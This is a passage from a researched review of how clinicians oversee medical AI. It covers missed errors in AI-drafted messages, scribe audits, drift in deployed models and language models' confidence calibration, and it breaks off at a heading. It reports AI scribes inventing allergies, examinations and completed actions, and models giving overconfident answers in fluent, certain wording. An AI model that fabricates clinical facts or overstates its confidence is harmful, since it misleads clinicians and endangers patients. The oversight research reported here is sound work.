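Biro and colleagues tested this kind of review in a study published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. They asked 20 practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four drafts contained serious errors. One got a drug's name wrong, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

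Of 20 physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages, between 13 and 15 failed to fix each error, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the four erroneous drafts, and that only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the erroneous drafts unedited.

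Those figures imply that between a fifth and two-fifths of the physicians edited a given faulty draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats edited drafts as properly checked would therefore overestimate how well its physicians review drafts.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 error-free drafts made the physicians less vigilant, much as automation bias does in diagnosis. Errors in real use are probably rarer than four in 18 drafts, which could make them harder to catch.

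The study was small, and the physicians may have taken less care than usual because no patient was at risk. All of them worked from drafts, so the results cannot show how they would have done alone. A physician who fails to recognise ketoacidosis in a parent's message might well have written the same reply without AI.

### An audit of three AI scribes

How often clinicians need to catch errors depends on how often the drafts contain them. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. Most consultations came from public collections of British and American recordings and transcripts, and the researchers wrote the other 40. None involved a real patient.

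The audit relied on AI. One model searched each note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then checked each of these against the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, many of them duplicates, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one finding.

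Some of the errors could easily harm a patient. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. That could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another note halved a dose of paracetamol. Two of the products wrote up telephone consultations as though the clinician had physically examined the patient. All three recorded plans as completed actions, such as a heart tracing that the patient still had to book.

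The scribes had no access to a patient record, so they made up names and dates that the record would have supplied. The rate falls to 24.8% without those errors.

The larger uncertainty is what counts as an error. The researchers compared several ways of reviewing 115 of the notes, which contained 1,295 possible errors. The lenient instruction for the model was to keep any possible error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

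| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, told to reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Second model, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes could therefore support a headline of "one note in four" or "nearly every note". Two clinicians checked small samples of the findings without knowing the models' verdicts. They judged 32 of the 33 findings that the models had accepted to be real errors, but also all 13 that the models had rejected. This suggests the strict count is too low by clinicians' standards. It could also mean that clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error.

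The method also affects which errors look most common. Omissions make up 23% of the findings in this audit but 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits by human reviewers. The models confirmed 6% of possible omissions, compared with 25% of possible fabrications, because it is easier to prove that a statement is false than to prove that a missing statement belonged in the note.

These rates don't show that AI notes are worse than the notes clinicians write. One scribe company's own study, cited by Fox and colleagues, found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), used AI to compare 98 clinician-written notes from the two public collections with their transcripts. It found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 per British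 note and 7.1 per American note. But clinicians who write their own notes have at least thought about each sentence, while those reviewing an AI draft may not have.

The audit did not test whether clinicians would have caught the errors before signing, although regulators rely on clinicians to do so. In Great Britain, an AI scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device, and the regulator's reasoning depends on that review. The findings suggest where a hurried reviewer should look first: allergies and medicines, examinations that may not have taken place, the patient's identity, the diagnosis given to the patient, and plans recorded as already carried out.

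### Light editing and full checking

A draft that needs few changes may still take a long time to check. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. The physicians estimated that they changed 8.3% of the content on average. They raised one minor concern and found no serious safety problem.

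The physicians nevertheless reported no time saving. They rated the time and effort saved at 4.79 on a ten-point scale, where 5 stood for writing the report by hand, which typically takes more than 15 minutes. One physician found the drafts clearly worse than writing by hand. Zhang and colleagues call this an accountability paradox, in which physicians check the whole report, however accurate it usually is, because they remain responsible for all of it.

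The pilot had only three reviewers, so it illustrates the problem but cannot show how common it is. The researchers asked about time instead of measuring it, and used a small model far weaker than those now available. They also planted no errors, so the pilot cannot show whether full checking would catch mistakes.

The physicians in Zhang's pilot checked everything and felt they saved no time, while most of those in the Biro study said the drafts reduced their mental workload, and most missed the errors. The tasks were different and both groups were small, but some of the time that AI drafts appear to save may come from clinicians checking less.

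Studies of real inboxes find modest time savings at best. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that response times fell by about 20 seconds per message, though the effort of reviewing drafts may offset this. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York in 2023 and 2024, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply, giving staff more to read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and describes low use in live pilots, inconsistent time savings and a nearly universal need for edits.

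Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an experiment in which adapting drafts to each physician's way of communicating improved accuracy by 33% and cut editing by 26%. Preum, one of the researchers, warns that without better drafts, doctors could end up "playing AI janitor and fixing mistakes". But a draft in the physician's own style may also be easier to approve without reading closely, so less editing is an improvement only if errors also fall.

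### What happens when the drafts double

Suppose a physician has 30 minutes to review 60 drafts, or 30 seconds each. At 240 words a minute, that is enough time to read 120 words once, with none left to open the patient's record. If 5% of the drafts, or three, contain a material error and the physician catches one of the three, roughly the rate in the Biro study, the other two reach patients.

The clinic then doubles the drafts to 120 without adding review time, so each draft gets 15 seconds. Six drafts contain an error. If the physician still catches a third of the errors, four get through, and more will if the shorter time makes the physician less careful. To keep the number of missed errors at two, the physician would have to catch two-thirds of the errors with half the time per draft.

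A better model could also keep the number at two by halving the error rate to 2.5%. But if a clinic gives physicians more drafts each time the model improves, it will lose much of the safety benefit.

Errors that clinicians miss can also spread to later documents. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, inserted an unsupported possible diagnosis into the hospital records of up to 300 patients and asked another AI model to summarise each stay. The diagnosis reappeared in about 25% of summaries when it could plausibly accompany the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it could not. Standard quality scores did not detectably change. A clinician reviewed 24 cases and judged 14 of the insertions to be genuinely unsupported. Seven of those reappeared, and five of the seven seemed likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. The experiment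 used old records and artificial errors, but it shows how a guess in one note could look like part of the patient's history in the next.

### Links to the source

One proposed remedy is to link each sentence in a draft to the passage that supports it, which should help reviewers catch invented facts. A reviewer who clicked on the aspirin allergy in the earlier example would find an inaudible answer, and clicking on an examination finding would show that the patient had only described a rash over the telephone.

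Links are much less useful for catching omissions, because the note has no sentence to link from when something is missing. A tool could instead mark the parts of the conversation that the note does not use, but most conversations contain plenty that doesn't belong in a note.

Little evidence shows that links speed up review. Zhang's team placed charts of the patient's data beside the text they supported, and the physicians rated the ease of finding information at 5.08, nearly identical to their usual practice. A link also helps only if the reviewer opens it, and a reviewer with 30 seconds per draft will not open many.

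### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI can read every draft in full. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues tested how well AI reviewers detect errors by having each one score two versions of each note, one with a single error added and one without. They measured how often the reviewer gave the flawed version the lower score, counting ties as half, so guessing would produce 0.5.

Eight designs of AI reviewer scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered statements, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The researchers suggest that omissions are harder to catch because they leave the model no statement to compare with the transcript. Rewording the instructions or asking the model eight times made little difference. Giving one reviewer more room to reason raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67.

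Changing the task helped more. The AI first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then checks whether each one is in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at a cost of about five cents per note. Both mostly failed when the missing fact was also mentioned elsewhere in the note. On notes from the commercial scribes, the researchers had to reset the thresholds before either method worked. (They run an AI reviewer of their own, which also did poorly on omissions.)

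If 150 of 1,000 notes had an omission and the second version performed as it did in the test, it would flag about 55 of the 150 incomplete notes and about 53 of the 850 complete ones. Roughly half its flags would be correct, a far higher share than for most hospital alerts. But about 95 incomplete notes would reach the clinician without a flag, and the clinician might assume they were complete.

Clinicians may have different weaknesses. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as plain errors, between a quarter and a third of each. It would therefore make sense to have the AI check the statements in the note while the clinician concentrates on what is missing. This division of work is untested, and it may suit messages better than notes. In Biro's study, anyone with enough medical knowledge could spot the omissions by reading the patient's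 short message, but a clinician can easily forget a detail from a 20-minute conversation by the end of the day.

### Checking a sample thoroughly

A hospital could also compare a sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits. This would measure how many errors clinicians miss, which counting edits cannot do. NHS England requires organisations that adopt scribes to obtain the supplier's error rate and keep auditing the scribes' notes, but its guidance sets no standard for counting errors.

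Audit results could mislead without a fixed standard. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, replacing one strict reviewing model with another raised the share of notes judged faulty from 27.8% to 54.8%. A hospital that changed reviewing models between audits might conclude that its AI scribe had got worse even though the scribe had not changed.

Small samples also give imprecise estimates. The 115 notes in the comparison produced an estimate of 27.8%, with a margin of error from 20.5% to 36.6%, which is too wide to distinguish two products whose rates differ by ten percentage points. Reviewing more notes need not be expensive, since the AI checks on all 565 cost about $530, but the hospital would have to keep recordings and share transcripts with outside companies. As in the later stages of the Utah pilot, sampling does little for a patient whose faulty note is not selected for review.

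### Physicians reviewing an AI's interview

Another approach is to make review a separate job with its own time. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE. The chatbot interviews the patient by text but may not offer a diagnosis or treatment advice, and a second AI agent checks each reply for either before the patient sees it. AMIE then writes a note and a proposed message to the patient. A physician later reviews the transcript, note and message side by side, and either edits and sends the message or arranges a follow-up.

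Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario went to AMIE, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all working under the same restrictions. The reviewing physicians did not know who had conducted the interview. They approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios, compared with 80% for the early-career physicians' messages. Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

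Independent raters judged that the reviewers' edits improved AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in about four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. The researchers found, however, that reviewers consistently corrected invented details. They also suggest that reviewers and raters may have wanted different things from a note, which would make some useful edits look harmful. Reviewers said the work took considerable effort, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

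The comparison favoured AMIE in some ways, because the clinicians had no training in this unusual format and may do better in their normal practice. But AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is much weaker than Google's current models.

As in the Utah pilot, clinicians who review the AI's work separately cannot recover a symptom that the AI never asked about. AMIE asked about 64% of the warning symptoms that the scenario writers considered important, more than either group of clinicians did, though good clinicians would not ask about every one. The reviewers could request a follow-up consultation, but several wanted an easier way to question the patient themselves.

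## Can clinicians notice when an AI system has changed?

Clinicians learn from experience when to trust an AI system, but that experience goes out of date if the system changes. Behavioural drift is a change over time in how an AI system performs or responds. It can be sudden or gradual, and it often happens without anyone changing the software.

### Where drift comes from

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* attributes drift in a model that nobody has modified to changes in patients, clinical practice, devices, coding systems, disease prevalence and upstream data. For example, a risk score may treat a certain blood test as a sign of risk because, in the old records used to train it, doctors ordered the test only when they were worried. If the hospital starts giving everyone that test on arrival, the score will rise for people who are not especially ill. If staff start recording a diagnosis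 under a code that the software ignores, the score can fall for patients who have that diagnosis.

New equipment can affect an AI system's output as much as new patients can. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 women screened by five NHS services. The team included Google researchers. The AI recommended recalling 6.3% of women for further tests when their images came from one model of Hologic scanner, and 10.9% when they came from a newer Hologic model. The two scanners imaged different women, so the equipment may not explain the whole gap. However, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a study of several sites and manufacturers, also suggests that equipment affects results.

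The researchers then ran the AI in the background at 12 London screening sites in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its alert threshold using data from 2016. After about two weeks, the AI's recall rates at the two services involved were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The AI still ranked mammograms by suspicion about as well as before, so the main problem was the threshold. When the team raised it, the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

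Developers can also change the software itself. *Healthcare AI Governance Needs Post Launch Control*, a trade press article, warns that vendors can update a model on their own schedules, so the version in use months after launch may not be the one the hospital assessed. Even an update that improves average accuracy can replace familiar errors with ones clinicians have not learned to look for. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* points out that no individual clinician can continuously audit the market for such changes.

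### A risk score for five million veterans

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) documents drift in a score that the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses nationwide. The Care Assessment Needs score estimates a veteran's chance of dying or going into hospital within 90 days. Its developers trained the version in the study on records from 2016, and the VA began using it in January 2019. The researchers recalculated the scores of more than five million veterans a year and checked what happened to those veterans.

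Among veterans whose scores put them in the top tenth for risk, 18.3% of those scored in 2016 died or went into hospital within 90 days, compared with 14.3% of those scored in 2020. The researchers estimate that this change produced 18,288 additional false positives. They found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Most of the changes in patients' data came with the COVID-19 pandemic, when veterans' office visits, telephone consultations and hospital stays shifted. Retraining the model without the variables that had changed most did not reduce the drift.

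Much of the fall can be explained by a drop in the share of all veterans who died or went into hospital, from 3.8% to 3.0%, rather than by a failing model. The VA's threshold always flags the top tenth of veterans, so when fewer die or go into hospital, more of the flags are false positives. The researchers' figures imply that the score flagged about 48% of the veterans who died or went into hospital in both years, so it was about as good at finding them as before. Some of the flagged veterans may also have stayed out of hospital because the flag brought them extra care, and they would count as false positives.

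The drift still mattered because VA offices use the flagged group to track whether high-risk veterans receive palliative care, and that measure becomes less reliable as more of the group turn out not to be at high risk. A physician with 1,000 patients would have about 100 flagged at any time. On average, 18 of them would die or be hospitalized under the old rate and 14 under the new one, and few physicians would notice a difference of four patients. Kolla and colleagues could measure the drift because they had 27.8 million observations.

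### An AI system that fails during use

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice a much larger decline while it is happening. The researchers asked 48 participants in Germany to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice presented as coming from an AI system. The instructions gave the system's accuracy as 96%, a figure taken from published data on AI for heart sounds.

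The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The researchers edited the advice by hand so that it was right for 90% of recordings in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked but did not learn whether their answers were correct.

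The experiment also tested cognitive forcing, which requires clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In principle, clinicians then use the AI's advice to update their own judgement rather than replace it. Half the participants worked this way and could revise their answers after seeing the advice. The other half saw the advice before they heard the recording.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, when the AI performed well, they were less accurate than it would have been alone. In the other three, when it performed poorly, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than they were unaided.

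The advice in the last block was always wrong, so 58% is also the share of the AI's errors that participants corrected. Guessing at random would have corrected 50%. Anyone who realised that the advice was always wrong could have answered every question correctly by choosing the opposite.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 (37.5%) said it had got worse.

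Cognitive forcing, which required participants to answer before seeing the advice, did not help. In the last block, participants who had answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Three people in each group noticed the decline unprompted. Scores varied widely within groups of only 24, so the 13-point gap could be due to chance and does not establish that cognitive forcing does harm. Everett and colleagues also found no overall benefit from making physicians answer first, although the AI in their study was usually right.

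### Why the decline was hard to notice

The participants who answered first became less confident in their unaided answers, although their accuracy did not fall. Their confidence had fallen significantly by the third block, while trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI's.

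This reaction is easier to understand if we calculate how often a physician and the AI would disagree. The table shows the results for a physician who classifies 75% of recordings correctly and makes errors unrelated to the AI's.

| AI accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten recordings |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 60% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 0% | 7.5 |

When the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, its errors quadruple, but this physician sees only one or two more disagreements. A few difficult recordings could produce the same increase. Since the physician is wrong on a quarter of recordings, a disagreement does not show who made the mistake. A more accurate physician would get a clearer signal, because a larger share of the disagreements would come from the AI's errors.

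Only 11 of the experiment's 48 participants were experienced doctors; 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were resident physicians. Results did not differ by experience, but with so few participants, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Every participant completed the blocks in the same order, from most to least reliable, so fatigue or practice could have affected the results along with declining reliability. The accuracy of unaided answers stayed steady, which suggests that fatigue was not the main explanation. The researchers also cannot separate the effect of the wrong advice in the last block from that of the mismatched sound and picture, which may have confused participants as well as warned them.

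Most real malfunctions are also likely to be subtler than an AI getting every yes-or-no question wrong, which probably means its labels have been reversed. Participants had no patient to examine, no other test results and no colleague to ask, all of which might have exposed the errors. Other conditions may have made the errors easier to notice than in practice. Participants had no patients waiting, and a fall from 90% to 50% over 30 recordings is much steeper than the drift in the veterans' score.

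### How many cases it takes to detect a change

A clinician who suspects a problem and carefully counts errors still needs a surprising number of cases. Let *p*₀ be the old error rate, *p*₁ the new one and *n* the number of cases with known outcomes. Accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real increase, the standard approximation is:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

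The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The square roots measure how much the error count varies by luck.

The formula gives about 69 cases for a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%. In 69 cases, the old rate would produce about seven errors on average and the new one about 14, so a sensible rule would be to raise the alarm at around 11 or 12 errors. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the formula gives about 390 cases. The error rate doubles in both examples, but errors are rarer in the second, so it takes far more cases to tell a real increase from bad luck. This means that a doubling of the error rate is harder to detect when an AI system is more accurate.

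Clinicians often never learn whether an output was right. For example, a patient sent home from an emergency department may go to a different hospital the next day. If outcomes are known for only one case in ten, noticing a change takes ten times as many outputs. The table applies this to the physician with 50 outputs a month and the hospital with 20,000 from the earlier comparison.

| Rise in error rate | Cases with known outcomes | Outputs needed if one outcome in ten is known | Time for one physician | Time for the hospital |
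|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 69 | 690 | 14 months | 1 day |
| 2% to 4% | 390 | 3,900 | 6.5 years | 6 days |

These times cover only collecting the cases. If an outcome takes 90 days to emerge, as with the veterans' score, both the physician and the hospital must wait another three months.

The formula also underestimates the number of cases needed, because it assumes the old error rate is known exactly. Someone who had to estimate that rate would need about 157 cases before the change and 157 after it to detect a rise from 10% to 20%, and about 900 before and 900 after to detect a rise from 2% to 4%.

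The calculation considers only the number of errors, so it sometimes underestimates clinicians' ability to notice a change. A nurse who sees a risk score for the wrong patient can report a fault after one case. A radiologist may notice that all the strange results come from a scanner installed last week. A change in how often a system raises an alarm is also much easier to detect than a change in how often it is right, because nobody has to wait for an outcome. By the same formula, the difference between recall rates of 6.3% and 10.9% in the NHS study would be detectable in about 210 mammograms, which a busy radiologist could read in a few days. Clinicians are therefore reasonably well placed to catch sudden, obvious or patterned faults, but badly placed to catch a modest rise in errors that look like the old ones.

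### What a hospital can monitor

Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions at scale. This supports the view that institutions should provide the main safeguard, but each method available to them misses some kinds of drift.

A hospital can combine results from all its clinicians and compare the AI's outputs with what happened to the patients. When a condition is rare, though, even a large set of cases may include too few patients with it to reveal a change. In the London deployment, Kelly and colleagues had 9,266 cases, of which 73 were cancers found at screening. If the AI had begun to miss 20% of such cancers instead of 10%, detecting the change would have taken about 69 cancers, nearly as many as the whole study found. The population screened also varied widely from week to week, which made drift harder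 to identify. Cancers that both the AI and the readers miss may not be found until the next screening round three years later.

Whether clinicians notice a change also depends on which performance measure they see. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* examined models that predict death after surgery, which occurs in about 1% of patients. During the pandemic, the standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk barely changed for some of the models. But when the share of deaths predicted was held fixed, those models' precision, the share of warnings that were correct, dropped sharply. A hospital dashboard that displayed only the ranking measure would not have revealed this drop.

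Treatment also makes outcomes harder to interpret, because a correct warning that leads to successful treatment can look like a false alarm. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes silent deployment, in which a hospital logs the AI's outputs without showing them to anyone making decisions, so they cannot affect the outcomes. This works well before launch or for testing a new version, but for a tool already in use, it would mean withholding potentially useful advice from some patients.

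An average error rate can hide serious harm to a small group. If the rate rises from 2% to 12% for the 5% of patients who use a new type of monitor and stays at 2% for everyone else, the overall rate rises only to 2.5%. Checking groups separately would reveal the problem, but each group has fewer cases. To detect a rise from 2% to 4% in a group that makes up 5% of patients, a hospital that learns the outcome for one output in ten would need about 78,000 outputs, or four months' worth at 20,000 a month. A hospital that tests 20 groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, should also expect an average of one false alarm each time it runs the tests. Even the NHS study, with nearly 116,000 women, had too few cancers in some ethnic and economic groups to support firm conclusions.

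**Control charts.** Repeating a test every month creates the same difficulty. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, a hospital has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. A control chart plots the error rate over time against limits that ordinary variation should rarely cross, commonly three standard deviations from the average. If a hospital checks 500 outputs a month and normally finds ten errors, the upper limit is about 19. Chance alone would push the count above it less than once in 20 years. If the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the chance of crossing the limit is slightly better than even each month and about 90% within three months. A rise to 2.5%, as in the new monitor example, would probably stay within the limits for a year. Control charts also need a stable period to set the baseline, which a new tool may not have had.

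A hospital can keep a fixed set of cases with known answers and run them through the software after every update. It gets a result the same day, without waiting for patients' outcomes. Vendors may update without much notice, so it makes sense to rerun the set on a schedule too. Generative systems can give different answers to the same question, so each case needs several runs before a hospital can tell the effect of an update from ordinary variation.

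This method detects changes in the software only. If only the patients or scanners have changed, last year's test cases will still produce the same results. This helps narrow down the cause when outcomes worsen. If the test results have not worsened too, the hospital should check for changes in its patients, equipment and data before blaming the vendor.

The overrides that clinicians make every day are available immediately and easy to collect. In the heart-sound experiment, they would have given a clear warning that the AI had changed. Participants answered 81% of recordings correctly in the first block, which means they overruled the AI on at most 29%. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and participants answered 58% correctly, so they overruled it on 58%. Their override rate at least doubled between these blocks of 480 responses each, although most of them did not notice that the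 system had changed.

A rising override rate does not show what has gone wrong. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, distinguish five reasons for an override:

- The clinician knows something about the patient that is not in the record.
- The clinician has the same information and disagrees.
- The clinician agrees but lacks the time or staff to act now.
- A local protocol requires something else.
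- The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

Only some overrides of the first two kinds suggest that the AI is wrong. A staff shortage could raise the override rate just as much. The researchers also describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought, which makes those acceptances nearly uninformative. The researchers work for a company, Altitude, and based their framework on its work with clinicians. They have not yet reported data that validate the framework.

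### Who does the monitoring

In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) reports that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found none that described a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch, though nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil does not name the review, which makes the claim hard to check. A study may also omit existing monitoring, so even an accurate count would not show that all 12 hospitals lacked it.

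Evans (2026), in a review of guidance frameworks, cites earlier work that found very low coverage of stakeholder engagement. Leaving clinicians out of monitoring would be a mistake because they can report things a chart doesn't show, such as that the laboratory has changed its equipment or that a tool's drafts have started leaving out allergies. A hospital needs a way for them to report these changes and someone assigned to read the reports. Both Yang and colleagues and *Vision–Language Models in Ultrasound Imaging* recommend assigning such duties in advance, including retesting after updates. Otherwise a hospital could detect drift and still leave the system running.

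### When clinicians' habits drift

Clinicians' behavior can change while the software stays the same. *Humanistic Meaning-Making and Behavioral Governance in AI-Mediated Nursing Care* (Hsieh, 2026) proposes the term "AI-mediated behavioral drift" for gradual shifts in attention, trust, communication, documentation and escalation that become normal after a hospital adopts AI. A nurse might start checking the risk score before looking at the patient, or copy AI-written summaries with less and less revision. Unlike automation bias, the term covers a set of habits that a whole ward can pick up. The article is a viewpoint with no data, and Hsieh offers the term provisionally.

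The radiologists who disagreed with their AI less over five years may have drifted in this way. Drift in clinicians can hide a decline in an AI system that a rise in overrides would otherwise reveal. Suppose an AI system makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs and clinicians override 12 of them. Two years later, it makes 40 errors in 1,000 outputs, but clinicians have become less attentive and still override only 12, so the number of errors they miss has risen from 8 to 28.

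To distinguish drift in the software from drift in clinicians' habits, a hospital would have to test each separately. It could rerun its fixed cases through the software and, once a year, ask clinicians to review a comparable set of outputs with known errors. If the software's results hold steady and the clinicians catch fewer errors, the clinicians' habits have changed. Clinicians who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, so the test would understate the problem. Hsieh would have hospitals treat such findings as a reason to redesign the workflow and discuss it as a team, without disciplining individual nurses. Staff who expect punishment would have little reason to report that they had stopped checking.

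## How uncertainty reaches clinicians and patients

Clinicians who cannot check every AI output closely need to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. Some AI systems give a confidence score, while others explain their reasoning, cite sources or withhold doubtful answers. However, the AI's confidence may not match how often it is right, the clinician may misread the signal or give it too much weight, and the clinician may tell the patient something more certain than the evidence allows.

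### What a confidence score should mean

Calibration applies to an AI system's confidence in its answers as well as to risk scores. If a system is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it marks as 80% confident should be right. If only 60 are right, the system is overconfident, and if 95 are right, it is underconfident. A single wrong answer is little evidence of poor calibration, because even a well-calibrated system should get about 20 of those 100 wrong.

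Well-calibrated confidence scores don't always help a clinician decide which outputs to check. Suppose System A and System B each get 800 of 1,000 outputs right. System A gives every output a confidence of 80%. System B gives 95% to 700 outputs, of which 665 are right, and 45% to the other 300, of which 135 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. A clinician with time to check 300 outputs thoroughly would find about 60 of System A's 200 errors, because its scores give no reason to pick one output over another. With System B, the clinician could check the 300 low-confidence outputs and find 165 of the 200 errors.

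Researchers often summarise calibration as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (*n* ÷ *N*) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group, *N* is the total number of answers, and Σ means adding the results for all the groups. If a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 40 right, the gap is 10 percentage points. If it gives another 50 at 60% and gets 30 right, there is no gap, so the overall error is 5 points.

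### Language models' calibration on medical questions

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave each of six models 2,000 exam-style medical questions and, after each answer, asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 |
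| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 |

Accurate models were not always well calibrated. Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 but overconfident. Calibration also varied by specialty, with an average error across models of 4.1 points for questions about skin and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, so a score of 90 may mean different things in different departments. Much stronger models have since replaced these six. GPT-5 was better calibrated than its two smaller versions, which is some reason to expect the newer models to be better calibrated too, but not proof that they are.

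Exam questions also differ from real cases because the right answer is always on the list. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the right answer is missing. On 500 ordinary questions, GPT-5 was right 82.8% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.9%. The researchers then replaced each correct answer with an option stating that there was not enough information to decide. GPT-5 chose that option only 19.2% of the time, and its average confidence fell only to 69.1%. GPT-4o chose it twice as often, but gave high-confidence wrong answers on 42.8% of questions, compared with 18.6% for GPT-5.

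This test was somewhat unfair to the models. The questions still contained enough information to work out the answer, so a model that knew the right diagnosis had no accurate option. Warning the models that details might be missing also barely changed their confidence, which the researchers count as a failure. But they had not removed any details, and accuracy barely changed either, so lower confidence would have made GPT-5's calibration worse.

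Hospitals will often lack information about a product's calibration. The review *Large language models in healthcare* found that only a minority of studies reported it. Users also can't count on fixing poor calibration by rewording their prompts. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested small models on questions about medical images and found no prompting strategy that consistently helped.

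### Why fluent wording is a poor guide

An unsure colleague will often hesitate or mention an alternative. Language models usually phrase their answers confidently even when their internal certainty is low, according to Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026), in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI*. They argue that a confident answer can make clinicians feel that a question is settled when the patient's condition is no clearer. The clinician may then lose the unease that would have prompted a second look. A colleague might also have expressed doubt or asked a follow-up question, which AI tools rarely do.

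Their article presents an argument, not an experiment. Sánchez also considers it plausible that fluent language worsens automation bias, but found that none of the studies reviewed tested this directly.

A numerical confidence score is easier to check against results than the tone of an answer. But a language model generates that score the same way as the rest of its text, so the score can differ from the probabilities the model calculates internally. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the correct answers, the confidence scores from Llama 3, a small open model, averaged 97%, while the probability it assigned to the option it chose averaged 28%.

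### How clinicians respond to confidence scores

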